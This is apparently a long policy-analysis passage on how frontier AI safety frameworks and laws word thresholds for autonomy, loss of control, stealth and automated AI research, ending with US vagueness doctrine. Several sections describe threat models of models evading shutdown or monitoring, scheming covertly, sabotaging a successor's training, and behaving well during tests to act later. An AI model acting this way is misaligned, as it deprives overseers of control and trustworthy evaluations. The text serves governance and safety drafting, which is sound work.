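OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU requirements, combines the two approaches. It defines loss of control as the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes evasion of a developer's or user's controls. It also includes serious crimes, but replaces California's phrase about human oversight with "autonomous conduct". The shorter wording drops "meaningful", so it no longer addresses cases where human supervision is only nominal.

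### Thresholds that combine several properties

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have both "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

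The threshold covers what the systems could do "if directed toward this goal", so it doesn't require a tendency towards sabotage. It combines an ability, the capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge, with two conditions that depend on how people use the system, reliance and access. The same model could therefore be above the threshold inside an AI company, where it might tamper with the training of its successor, and below it in an office that uses it to draft letters. A company could also bring a model back below the threshold by taking away its access. That makes sense if access is the source of the danger, but it means the threshold can't be applied to a model before anyone has decided how to use it.

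The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its threshold for "stealth and situational awareness" by ability. A model reaches the threshold if its instrumental reasoning (working out what steps would serve a goal) lets it use details of its surroundings and get around basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind considers the model's tendencies later, when it assesses the remaining risk. This version also moves an earlier, exploratory section on misalignment into a joint section with AI research.

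In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues measure two kinds of reasoning that they believe a model needs for scheming, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing an aim its developer did not intend. If they are right, a low score is evidence that a model can't scheme effectively, provided it was trying to do well, but a high score doesn't show that it will scheme.

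OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a "long-horizon sequence of actions" sufficient for a serious threat, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". The definition doesn't specify a number of hours; the horizon is as long as the attack requires, so the wording won't go out of date as models improve. However, a tester has to simulate a whole attack or infer from its parts whether a model could complete it.

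The company's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation is much harder to meet. A model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and carry out illegal activities that together cause severe harm. The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so a model that could copy itself across the internet and pay for its servers with legal freelance work would not qualify.

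The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar problem. Its first tier for loss of control covers models that fall short of expert-level work and deceive only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. The second tier requires both expert-level work and a reliable ability to evade detection. A model that does expert-level work but is bad at evading detection fits neither tier. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

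Different evidence would settle each phrase:

| Phrase | Meaning it picks | Ability, tendency or use | Test that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Varying levels of autonomy" (EU AI Act) | Acting without approval, to almost any degree | Ability, as part of the design | Check whether a person specifies each output |
| "Level of autonomy" (Annex XIII) | Unspecified | Probably ability | None until the Commission chooses a scale |
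| "Capabilities to operate autonomously" (EU Code) | Acting without approval | Ability | Set tasks and allow no human help after the first instruction |
| Loss of control (EU Code) | None of the five; it describes what people can do | Result of ability, tendency and use together | Hold shutdown and correction drills |
| "No meaningful human oversight" (SB 53) | Acting without approval | Use | Examine logs of what people saw and could stop |
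| "Evading the control" (SB 53) | Getting past obstacles set by people | Conduct, which may reveal a tendency | Place barriers in a sandbox and review real incidents |
| Stealth and situational awareness (Google DeepMind) | Getting past oversight | Ability | Run reasoning tests like those of Phuong and colleagues |
| Long-range autonomy (OpenAI) | Acting without approval and completing long tasks | Ability | Simulate an attack from start to finish |
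| Autonomous replication and adaptation (OpenAI) | Sustaining and copying itself | Ability | Simulate servers, payments and shutdown attempts on a closed network |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings (Anthropic) | Acting without approval and getting past oversight | Ability and use | Audit the model's access and test whether it can sabotage work unnoticed |

### Why planning is hard to observe

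The EU Code lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among the capabilities that companies must consider. Its glossary doesn't define "planning" or "long-horizon", though it defines ordinary words such as "appropriate". A horizon could be the number of steps in a task, the hours the work takes or how far in the future the goal lies. If it means how far in the future the goal lies, any chatbot that can draft a 30-year pension plan has the capability.

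Even with a clear definition of the horizon, a tester can't directly observe whether a model is planning. A model may finish a large project by following a plan or by reacting sensibly to one error message after another, and a tester who sees only the result can't tell which. It may also write an excellent plan without following it.

Reading the model's written reasoning helps, but OpenAI's second tier for loss of control already accounts for models that can evade this monitoring. A short test might show no sign of the plan a regulator would fear most, which is to behave well now and act later.

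Drafters therefore use completed tasks as indirect evidence of planning. If a task has many parts that depend on each other, a model is unlikely to finish it without something that works like planning, and a tester can check whether the result is right. But a model may succeed without planning because it has seen many similar projects, or fail even if it can plan because it lacks a tool. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so a failure late in a task may be a failure of memory.

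### Anthropic's 2 to 8 hour test

An early version of Anthropic's policy tested autonomy with "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". Of the five properties, this covers only the ability to complete tasks that take experts a long time. The model's own running time doesn't affect the result, and a model could pass without being able to copy itself or get past an obstacle. A later chapter explains how testers measure task length.

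The phrase doesn't specify how many of the tasks a model must complete, although it looks numerical. Suppose a set has five tasks that take an expert 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 hours. A model that completes the three shortest has done 60% of the tasks but only 9 of the 23 hours of work, or 39%. One tester could report that the model does most 2 to 8 hour tasks, and another that it fails at tasks that take close to a full working day.

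The number of attempts also affects the result. If a model has a 30% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in four is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. But a person or an automatic check has to pick out the successful attempt. Using a person gives the model human help in a test of autonomy, while using an automatic check limits the result to work that software can check. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its October 2024 review of its own compliance that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as running several attempts and keeping the best.

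The same review disclosed that Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy named for the autonomy evaluation. The company believed the new tasks tested the 2 to 8 hour level better, but conceded that the policy "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update" before such a change.

The dispute is over whether the named tasks were part of the definition or just one way of testing it. Anthropic changed its threshold without amending its policy if the tasks were part of the definition, but only improved its measurement if they were an example. Both readings are reasonable, though the word "placeholder" supports reading them as an example. Anthropic reported that its next policy resolved the ambiguity. If a statute had the same ambiguity, a developer could use it to replace a test that its model was about to fail. A sentence stating whether the description or the task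 list prevails would have prevented the problem.

### Drafting choices

If drafters define autonomy as an ability, the definition can apply before a model is released, and developers can't avoid it by promising close supervision. But the definition also covers models that nobody will ever run unsupervised, and a careless tester may miss the ability.

A definition based on tendency tracks the danger more closely than one based on capability, since a capable model with no tendency to evade control is much less worrying. But tendencies can change with the circumstances. OpenAI's usual pre-deployment tests missed its long-running model's unwanted behaviour, which staff discovered only by using the model. I wouldn't make a legal duty depend on someone first showing that a model has a bad tendency, because that may come too late.

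Access and supervision are the easiest to check, using permissions and logs, and also the easiest for a developer to change. A definition based on them works for duties about running a system, such as ensuring that certain people can stop it, but works badly for duties about securing a model against theft, because a thief won't keep the developer's access limits or supervision in place.

Specifying task length in hours makes a threshold easier to test, but the number goes out of date. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for misaligned systems instead refers to a "moderate capacity", wording that will last longer but is far easier to dispute.

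Another option is to include autonomy in the definition of a particular dangerous task instead of treating it as a separate capability. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold does this. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack "given only a high level desired goal". The second phrase is especially useful because it specifies what the human may contribute. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet this threshold. The drawback of this approach is that each dangerous task needs its own definition, so tasks that nobody anticipated are not covered.

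The same approach improves the phrase "a model able to automate AI research":

> a model able to carry out AI research, given only a research goal, without a person choosing or approving its intermediate steps

This makes clear that the definition is about ability and about acting without approval. It also creates a new loophole, because a model that leaves one decision a week to a person and does everything else itself would fall outside the definition. Changing "a person choosing or approving" to "a person making a substantial contribution to" would close the loophole, but people would then argue about what counts as "substantial".

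## Wording the automation of AI research

A definition based on autonomy may miss much of what worries people about automated AI research, because a laboratory can greatly speed up its research without ever letting a model work unsupervised. AI companies have mostly worded their thresholds in two other ways. Substitution thresholds are met when AI could replace the researchers, and acceleration thresholds are met when AI has sped up AI progress.

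AI can speed up a laboratory's research without replacing its researchers, or replace them without speeding up the research. Suppose a laboratory gives its 1,000 researchers a model that writes and runs their experiments, and its rate of progress doubles. It still needs all 1,000 people, so it falls short of a substitution test. If a second laboratory replaces its whole research staff with a model that works exactly as fast and as well as they did, it passes the substitution test, but its models improve at the old pace.

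It is easy to overlook that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that the catastrophic risk from its current models automating research was very low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the report did not adequately support this argument and missed the possibility of substantial acceleration short of full automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's thresholds, similarly objects that OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity requires "automating" attacks, although AI might give human hackers a massive boost first.

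The two wordings also differ in when evidence becomes available. A tester can check whether a model could substitute for researchers by giving it their tasks before the company puts it to work. Evidence of acceleration is available only after months of use, unless the definition accepts a forecast.

### Anthropic's thresholds in 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It reached the upper level if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, which means growth in training compute when better algorithms count as extra compute. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It set the upper level at two years of such growth in one year, or roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35).

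The December 2025 review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found this wording fairly precise but lacking a method of measurement, and both judgments were justified. The review gave all twelve companies low overall scores, between 8% and 35%, though precision was only one of its criteria.

The lower threshold had no number, but it described a job that people could picture. The word "remote" sensibly limited the job to work that someone can do at a computer. But an entry-level job changes as the tools improve. A new researcher who wrote code in 2024 may spend 2026 checking code that models wrote. If the threshold refers to the job as it is at the time of assessment, it becomes harder to meet every time a model takes over part of the job. Defining the job as it was on a specific date would have fixed this.

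In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the reference to an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic invited suspicion by abandoning the threshold just as its models approached it, but the related duty largely survived. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to describe the risks from models pursuing their own aims and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

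### Three wordings in five months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced both levels with one. A model reached the new level if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The new version dropped the thousandfold figure, so it no longer indicated what "progress" meant.

Readers soon pointed out that the phrase could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2. This version also brought back substitution. The threshold now had two routes, and either was enough:

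- Anthropic's models could "fully substitute" for everyone on its research and engineering staff who works on AI research, at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as "within a factor of 5".
- Anthropic observed or expected AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and it was plausible that automation accounted for a substantial part of the doubling.

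Anthropic described the April revision as minor on its website, but the policy's list of changes mentioned "some substantive changes", including the new baseline. Version 3.0 compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024. Version 3.1 compared it with a hypothetical present in which AI had contributed little to research, so the baseline can no longer be observed.

The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), kept that imaginary baseline and added a historical one. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, where "extended" means over at least three model generations. That minimum applies only to the baseline, and the policy doesn't specify how long the doubled rate has to last.

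Suppose a capability score rose by at most 10 points a year before AI helped much with research. Easy improvements have since run out, and without AI the score would now rise by only 4 points a year. With AI it still rises by 10. That is more than double the rate without AI, so it meets the speed condition in version 3.1, but it falls far short of the 20 points a year that version 3.4 requires.

Anthropic made the change with cases in mind where gains from AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes. In such cases, it argued, there may be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. The threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", a process in which AI systems build better AI systems at a growing rate. Anthropic added that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

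The argument holds if the danger is runaway speed, but it is weaker if the danger is that people no longer understand or control research done mostly by AI. In the example, the laboratory depends on AI for most of its progress (6 of the 10 points), yet neither part of the definition is met unless the AI could replace every researcher.

Version 3.4 was still the latest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

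### What a doubled rate means

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain in effective compute. Each year's gain multiplies the one before, so two normal years would produce a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the rate therefore means an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold.

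Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less. Researchers improve algorithms, but they can't increase the supply of chips. Even if doubled productivity doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, in a year algorithms would gain 9-fold while computing power still gained 3-fold. The total would be 27-fold, which is a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold, two years' worth, with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, or three times as fast as usual. In practice, doubled productivity would probably achieve even less, since researchers who have ideas twice as quickly still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

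The same total can have different causes, which is why the policy also has an attribution test:

| Growth in computing power | Gain from algorithms | Total gain | Speed | Result under the acceleration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | Normal | Not met |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 times normal | Not met |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold | Double | Met, if automation plausibly produced much of the extra gain |
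| 27-fold | 3-fold | 81-fold | Double | Not met, because extra hardware explains the doubling |
| 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | Double | Disputable |

In the last row, better algorithms account for half of the extra speed. Under the policy, the doubling must be "substantially attributable" to automation, and people could reasonably disagree about whether half is substantial. They could also disagree about how sure Anthropic has to be. The policy first describes an acceleration whose causes "likely" relate to automation, but under its detailed test this need only be "plausible", and a 30% chance is plausible but not likely.

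The detailed test has a further condition, which Anthropic tightened in July. Version 3.1 required that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration if it continued, while version 3.4 requires that it seem "likely" to do so. A laboratory whose progress had doubled because of AI could argue that it had not met the threshold if it expected the new speed to level off.

The phrase "observe or expect" lets the threshold apply early. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. If the text had required observation, Anthropic would have had to wait. The drawback is that two careful readers can expect different things and have no data to settle the disagreement.

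### What counts as a competitive cost

The cost condition is the most useful part of the substitution test. Without it, the test would count a model that could replace a researcher only with computing too expensive for any laboratory to use that way. With a factor of 5, a model that replaces $1,000 worth of a researcher's time meets the condition if it costs up to $5,000, but not if it costs $10,000. A limit above 1 makes sense because a laboratory might pay extra for a model it can copy a thousand times.

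But the policy doesn't specify which costs count, and in AI research the experiments may cost more than the people. Suppose a researcher costs $1,000 a day and runs $4,000 worth of experiments a day. A model costs $8,000 a day and runs the same experiments. If only the worker's cost counts, the model is 8 times as expensive and fails the test. If the experiments count too, the totals are $12,000 and $5,000, so the model is only 2.4 times as expensive and passes.

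The automation level in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covered a model that could fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving ...", at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". "All-inclusive" suggests that the cost of experiments counts. "Approximately comparable" is vaguer than a factor of 5 and probably stricter, since most people would not call $5,000 comparable to $1,000.

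The word "any" is also ambiguous. A model that can replace "any team" could mean one that can replace every team, or just one team. If one is enough, a model that automates a five-person data-cleaning team has reached the level. Writing "every team" or "at least one team" would have removed the doubt.

Amazon's 2025 framework set a much higher threshold. A model had to be capable of fully automating the research, development and deployment of frontier models that themselves posed severe risk. A tester would therefore have to judge the dangers of models that don't exist yet. Because of the word "fully", a model that automated all but one minor step would arguably not qualify, and the framework had no other test it could meet. Anthropic's phrase "fully substitute" is similarly strict, but Anthropic also has an acceleration test, which can still apply to a laboratory that keeps a few people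 in the process.

Google DeepMind's framework also had an acceleration level, which covered a model that had been used to speed up AI development so that progress was "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. The framework gave no figure for "substantially" and no dates for the historical rates. Progress 20% faster than in the past two years might qualify, or the level might require progress three times as fast as in the past ten.

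### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's framework sets an early and a late threshold for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the early threshold, called High, if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This threshold measures how much the model helps researchers, not whether it can replace them or whether its help speeds up AI progress.

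Fixing the comparison to 2024 avoids the problem with Anthropic's entry-level researcher, whose job kept changing, but the threshold is still awkward to apply. The direct method would be to give some researchers a human assistant and others the model, then compare how much they got done. Few companies would hire hundreds of engineers for that, so OpenAI has to infer the answer from tests and its staff's experience.

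OpenAI's Critical level covers a model capable of "recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". A model reaches this level if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its model o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that speed.

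The definition doesn't quite match what it defines, because a model could meet the lagging indicator without fully automating research. This could happen if excellent tools helped human researchers work five times as fast. It may be good for the definition to cover this case, because such a company would be just as worrying, but its lawyers could use the words "fully automated" to argue that the definition doesn't apply.

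The example also shows that "generational improvement" is ambiguous. If a fivefold acceleration would shorten the step from o1 to o3 to four weeks, the step originally took about 20 weeks. That fits the 19 weeks between the full releases of the two models, in December 2024 and April 2025. But only 14 weeks passed between OpenAI's first preview of o1 in September 2024 and its announcement of o3 that December. Measured between those dates, a fivefold acceleration would mean less than three weeks per generation. The company would also have to decide which later models were "equivalent" steps, since o3 was a very large improvement on some tests and a modest one on others.

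OpenAI may soon change the wording. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still had a section on tests for the High level of self-improvement. The wording may also matter for legal compliance, because OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) builds on parts of the Preparedness Framework.

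These are the main terms that a drafter borrowing from the companies would have to define:

| Threshold | Type | Compared with | Number | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025, lower level | Substitution | An entry-level remote researcher | None | The date of the job description |
| Anthropic, July 2026, first route | Substitution | Its entire research staff | 5 times the cost | Which costs count |
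| Anthropic, July 2026, second route | Acceleration | Progress without AI, expected and past | 2 times the speed | "Aggregate capabilities", "substantially attributable" |
| OpenAI, High | Help to researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | None | "Highly performant", how to measure the effect |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading | Substitution | Human research scientists | None | "Superhuman" |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging | Acceleration | Progress in 2024 | 5 times the speed | "Generational model improvement", "several months" |
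| Google DeepMind, 2025, automation | Substitution | A team of Google researchers | None | "Any team", "approximately comparable" |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, acceleration | Acceleration | Historical rates | None | "Substantially accelerating", the years that count |
| Amazon, 2025 | Substitution | All the work of making and deploying a frontier model | None | Whether one human decision defeats "fully" |

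### Whether OpenAI's Critical level comes too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 essay, argues that the Critical level takes effect too late and that nobody can measure it. The essay gives little weight to the leading indicator, since little time to act remains once a model outperforms the best human scientists. It mainly criticizes the lagging indicator, estimating that if "several months" means six, the equivalent of roughly three years of progress will have accumulated before OpenAI has to stop.

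Five times normal speed for six months is 30 months of progress, so "roughly three years" rounds up from two and a half. The company would have made six months of that progress at normal speed, so it ends up two years ahead of schedule. If "several" means three months, the company makes only 15 months of progress in total.

However, the essay assumes that progress jumps straight from normal speed to five times normal, which favors OpenAI. If the speed instead rose steadily from one to five times normal over a year, it would average three, and that year would contain 36 months of progress. Adding the six months at full speed brings the total to 66 months. The first 36 would not count toward the threshold, because the definition starts counting only at five times normal speed.

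The two indicators are alternatives, so the leading one could take effect sooner. But the framework doesn't define "superhuman" for a scientist. A model might outperform everyone at running experiments and still be mediocre at choosing which ones to run. The lack of a definition is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule that it tracks a capability in this way only if tests can closely follow the capability's potential for severe harm.

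The essay points out that OpenAI never defines a generational improvement or a way to compare releases, and expresses doubt that anyone could reliably detect the acceleration. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in the field, has estimated how long better algorithms take to halve the computing power needed for training. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and the essay concludes that with this much uncertainty, even a fivefold acceleration might be undetectable.

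The first of these points is right, but the second goes too far. The top of Epoch AI's range is about 3.2 times the bottom, so a fivefold change would stand out. Gains from later stages of training, which produced many recent advances, are harder to measure, according to the essay. Anthropic's doubling, mentioned in the essay as a contrast to OpenAI's factor of five, would also be harder to detect because it falls within the 3.2-fold range.

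The essay instead proposes that companies halt once an independent body determines that models can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months. This threshold would be much easier to test, but it would no longer measure acceleration.

### The case for high thresholds

One argument for a high threshold is that crossing it is easier to detect. Requiring the threshold to be met for several months also helps, because a single impressive release may result more from luck or timing than from automation.

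A low threshold can also impose duties on models that don't need them, and each correction makes the next threshold a little easier to dismiss. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt without human help. The company later concluded that these abilities, at the levels it had first chosen, did not justify those safeguards. In October 2024 it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

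The consequences of reaching a threshold matter even more. OpenAI's Critical level requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A false alarm would be extremely expensive, so a demanding test makes sense. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has milder consequences in most circumstances. Reaching it commits the company to an outside review if the company removes important information from the public version of its risk report. The policy also lists much stricter safeguards for this threshold, but as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. Because OpenAI's factor of five leads to a halt while Anthropic's factor of two can lead to a review, the two figures aren't really competing definitions of the same threshold.

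High thresholds leave little time to react. If AI progress is running at five times its normal speed, a company that spends two months deciding what to do lets ten months' worth of ordinary progress go by. A high threshold is therefore reasonable only if a lower one has already forced the company to prepare. OpenAI's High level forces some preparation. It requires stronger security, and OpenAI wants to have made significant progress, by the time a model reaches it, on the safety research and operations needed at the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the High level is not set too high, because models below it aren't frightening in their ability to automate AI research. Anthropic's policy has had no equivalent threshold for AI research since the company dropped the one based on an entry-level researcher, though Anthropic concedes that earlier or more easily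 measured thresholds may be sensible.

### Joining the two tests

A drafter doesn't have to choose between substitution and acceleration. Anthropic's "or" is worth copying, because each test covers a gap in the other. Applied to the phrase from the first chapter, it gives a definition in two parts:

> (a) a model able to do the work of a developer's entire research staff, at no more than five times the cost, without a person choosing or approving its intermediate steps; or
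>
> (b) a developer whose rate of AI progress has doubled, or that expects it to double, largely because of AI

The second part closes the loophole from the last chapter. A company can no longer avoid the definition by reserving one decision a week for a person, because its research would progress just as fast.

But part (a) describes a model, while part (b) describes a company. In November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met a day after publishing a system card in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it. Zinner points out that both can be true. If a law required companies to secure "the model" that had crossed the threshold, nobody could tell from part (b) which model that was. Part (a) therefore suits duties about a particular model, such as protecting it from theft, while part (b) suits duties about the whole company, such as reporting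 its rate of progress or admitting inspectors.

"Largely" is a deliberate change from Anthropic's "substantially". It most naturally means more than half, so it would settle the disputed row of the table above by excluding a developer whose extra speed came equally from hardware and algorithms. A legislature that wanted to cover that developer could write "at least half" instead.

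## How much vagueness courts accept

Any definition of automated AI research needs a few words of degree, such as "largely" or "substantial". American judges have enforced such words for more than a century, even in criminal cases, but they have also struck down laws that looked more exact. A drafter therefore needs to know why judges upheld some laws and struck down others.

### Open texture and vagueness

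Hart borrowed the term "open texture" from the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann, whose essay *Verifiability* (1945) distinguishes it from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people disagree about which shades count, and an agreed color chart would settle the disagreement. "Gold" isn't vague, because chemists have exact tests for it, but it does have open texture. Waismann imagined a substance that passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. The chemists' definition doesn't settle whether this substance is gold, because nobody had such a case in mind. Waismann concluded that more exact rules can remove vagueness but not open texture.

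The threshold of 10^26 operations is precise, but new cases can still raise doubt about which operations count. Suppose a developer has an old model write the training text for a new one, and uses more computing power on the writing than on the training. A more precise number wouldn't settle whether the writing counts toward the threshold.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that legal rules have an "open texture", meaning that their application is uncertain in some cases, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they missed. In his example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, the lawmakers had weighed quiet against the convenience of drivers, but not against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Hart regarded this uncertainty as only partly a defect, because a rule that fixed every answer in advance would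 settle some questions before anyone understood them.

### When an exact rule pays for itself

Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so in Kaplow's 1992 analysis the choice between them depends largely on how often people have to apply the law.

Suppose officials would spend $2 million developing an exact test for whether a model can automate AI research, and each use would cost $10,000. A standard would cost $200,000 to write, but each use would take $100,000 worth of lawyers' and experts' time.

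| Times applied | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.05 million | $0.7 million |
| 20 | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| 100 | $3 million | $10.2 million |

The rule is cheaper once people have used it more than 20 times. Kaplow counted a use every time someone has to work out what the law requires, and most uses never reach a court.

A speed limit applies to millions of journeys a day, so the research behind it costs almost nothing per trip. A definition of dangerous AI capabilities would be used far less often, because frontier AI has few developers. If six of them each release four models a year, they apply the definition 24 times a year, and the rule's total cost falls level with the standard's after ten months. But a test of AI capability can go out of date sooner. If the test lasts six months, the developers use it 12 times, and the rule costs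 $2.12 million in total, compared with $1.4 million for the standard.

The answer reverses if developers also have to check models during training. Six companies that each ran the test every week would together run it 156 times in six months. The rule would then cost $3.56 million and the standard $15.8 million. A drafter therefore needs to decide how often the duty applies before choosing between a rule and a standard.

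These sums leave out the harm from wrong answers, which may be much greater, as when a cheap test misses a dangerous model. They also leave out precedent. A court's first decision under a standard can work like a rule for everyone who comes later. Precedent helps less in a field with so few developers, because few cases will reach a judge, and the models in them may be obsolete by the time of the ruling.

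One statute can use both rules and standards. A rule suits whatever stays the same from year to year, such as the 15 days that SB 53 allows for reporting a critical safety incident. The capability changes faster, so a standard suits it better, or a rule that is easy to revise.

### What American courts require

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution forbid the government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a law violates this requirement if it doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it gives police, prosecutors and juries so little guidance that they can apply it arbitrarily.

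A law isn't void just because it depends on a matter of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), traders faced criminal charges under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The Supreme Court had read the Act as banning only conduct that "unduly" restricted competition, and the traders objected that nobody could know in advance what a jury would consider undue. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected this objection, writing that the law is full of instances where "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree.

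In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Court struck down a law whose wording looked much easier to measure. The Oklahoma law made it a crime for contractors on public works to pay less than the "current rate" of daily wages "in the locality". Workers doing the same job earned different amounts, so there was no single current rate, and a locality could be a town or a much larger area. The Court held that people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess" at the law's meaning. It explained that similar laws had survived because they used terms with a well-known technical meaning or a settled meaning in earlier law. "Floating-point operation" has a well-known technical meaning, but "autonomy" doesn't.

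The setting where a law applies can also make a vague term clear enough. *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) concerned an ordinance against willfully making noise next to a school that "disturbs or tends to disturb" its classes. The Court upheld it, remarking that nobody can expect "mathematical certainty" from language. Schools have fixed hours and a known purpose, so people can tell whether a noise disrupts a class. The Court also expected the Illinois courts to apply the ordinance only to actual or imminent disruption.

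Businesses get less protection from vague laws than individuals do. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a village near Chicago required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop that sold pipes and rolling papers sued before the village had enforced the ordinance against it, and lost. The Court explained that economic regulation can be vaguer because businesses can study the law before they act and ask officials what it means. The Court also tolerates more vagueness where the penalties are civil, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe.

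Requiring knowledge also helps, because it protects people who make an honest mistake about a borderline case. In the Flipside case, a shop could hardly "market" a pipe for use with drugs by accident. But the requirement helps only if the law specifies which fact a person must know. A ban on releasing a model that the developer knows has completed a specified task without human help is much safer from a vagueness challenge than a ban on knowingly releasing "a highly autonomous model", which leaves the developer guessing what "highly" means.

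Most of these considerations favor SB 53. The companies with the heaviest duties are large and have lawyers, and the penalties are civil and capped at $1 million per violation. But the Court demands more precision when a law might deter speech, so companies that challenge AI laws often argue that the laws restrict their speech.

Officials can also create a vagueness problem by changing how they read a law. *FCC v. Fox* (2012) concerned a ban on "indecent" broadcasts. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swearing, but it changed its policy in 2004 and then applied the new one to programs from 2002 and 2003. These included awards shows with a single expletive and a drama with about seven seconds of nudity. The Court set aside the decisions because the broadcasters had no notice of the new policy when the programs aired. It didn't decide whether "indecent" was itself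 too vague. A regulator that decides in June that capability tests must give the model a code editor would face the same problem if it punished a company for running a test without one in March.

### Judging risk by an imagined case

Many AI laws define danger by risk. Since 2015, the Supreme Court has struck down three clauses in other laws that did the same. One was in the Armed Career Criminal Act, which set a minimum sentence of 15 years for illegally possessing a gun after three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The clause defined violent felonies to include any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".

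The Court's earlier decisions told judges to estimate how dangerous the "ordinary case" of a crime was, ignoring what the defendant had actually done. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the earlier crime was possession of a short-barreled shotgun. One judge might picture a collector who kept the gun in a cupboard, and another might picture a robber carrying it to a bank. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion held that the combination of two uncertainties, how to identify the ordinary case and how much risk was enough, made the clause void.

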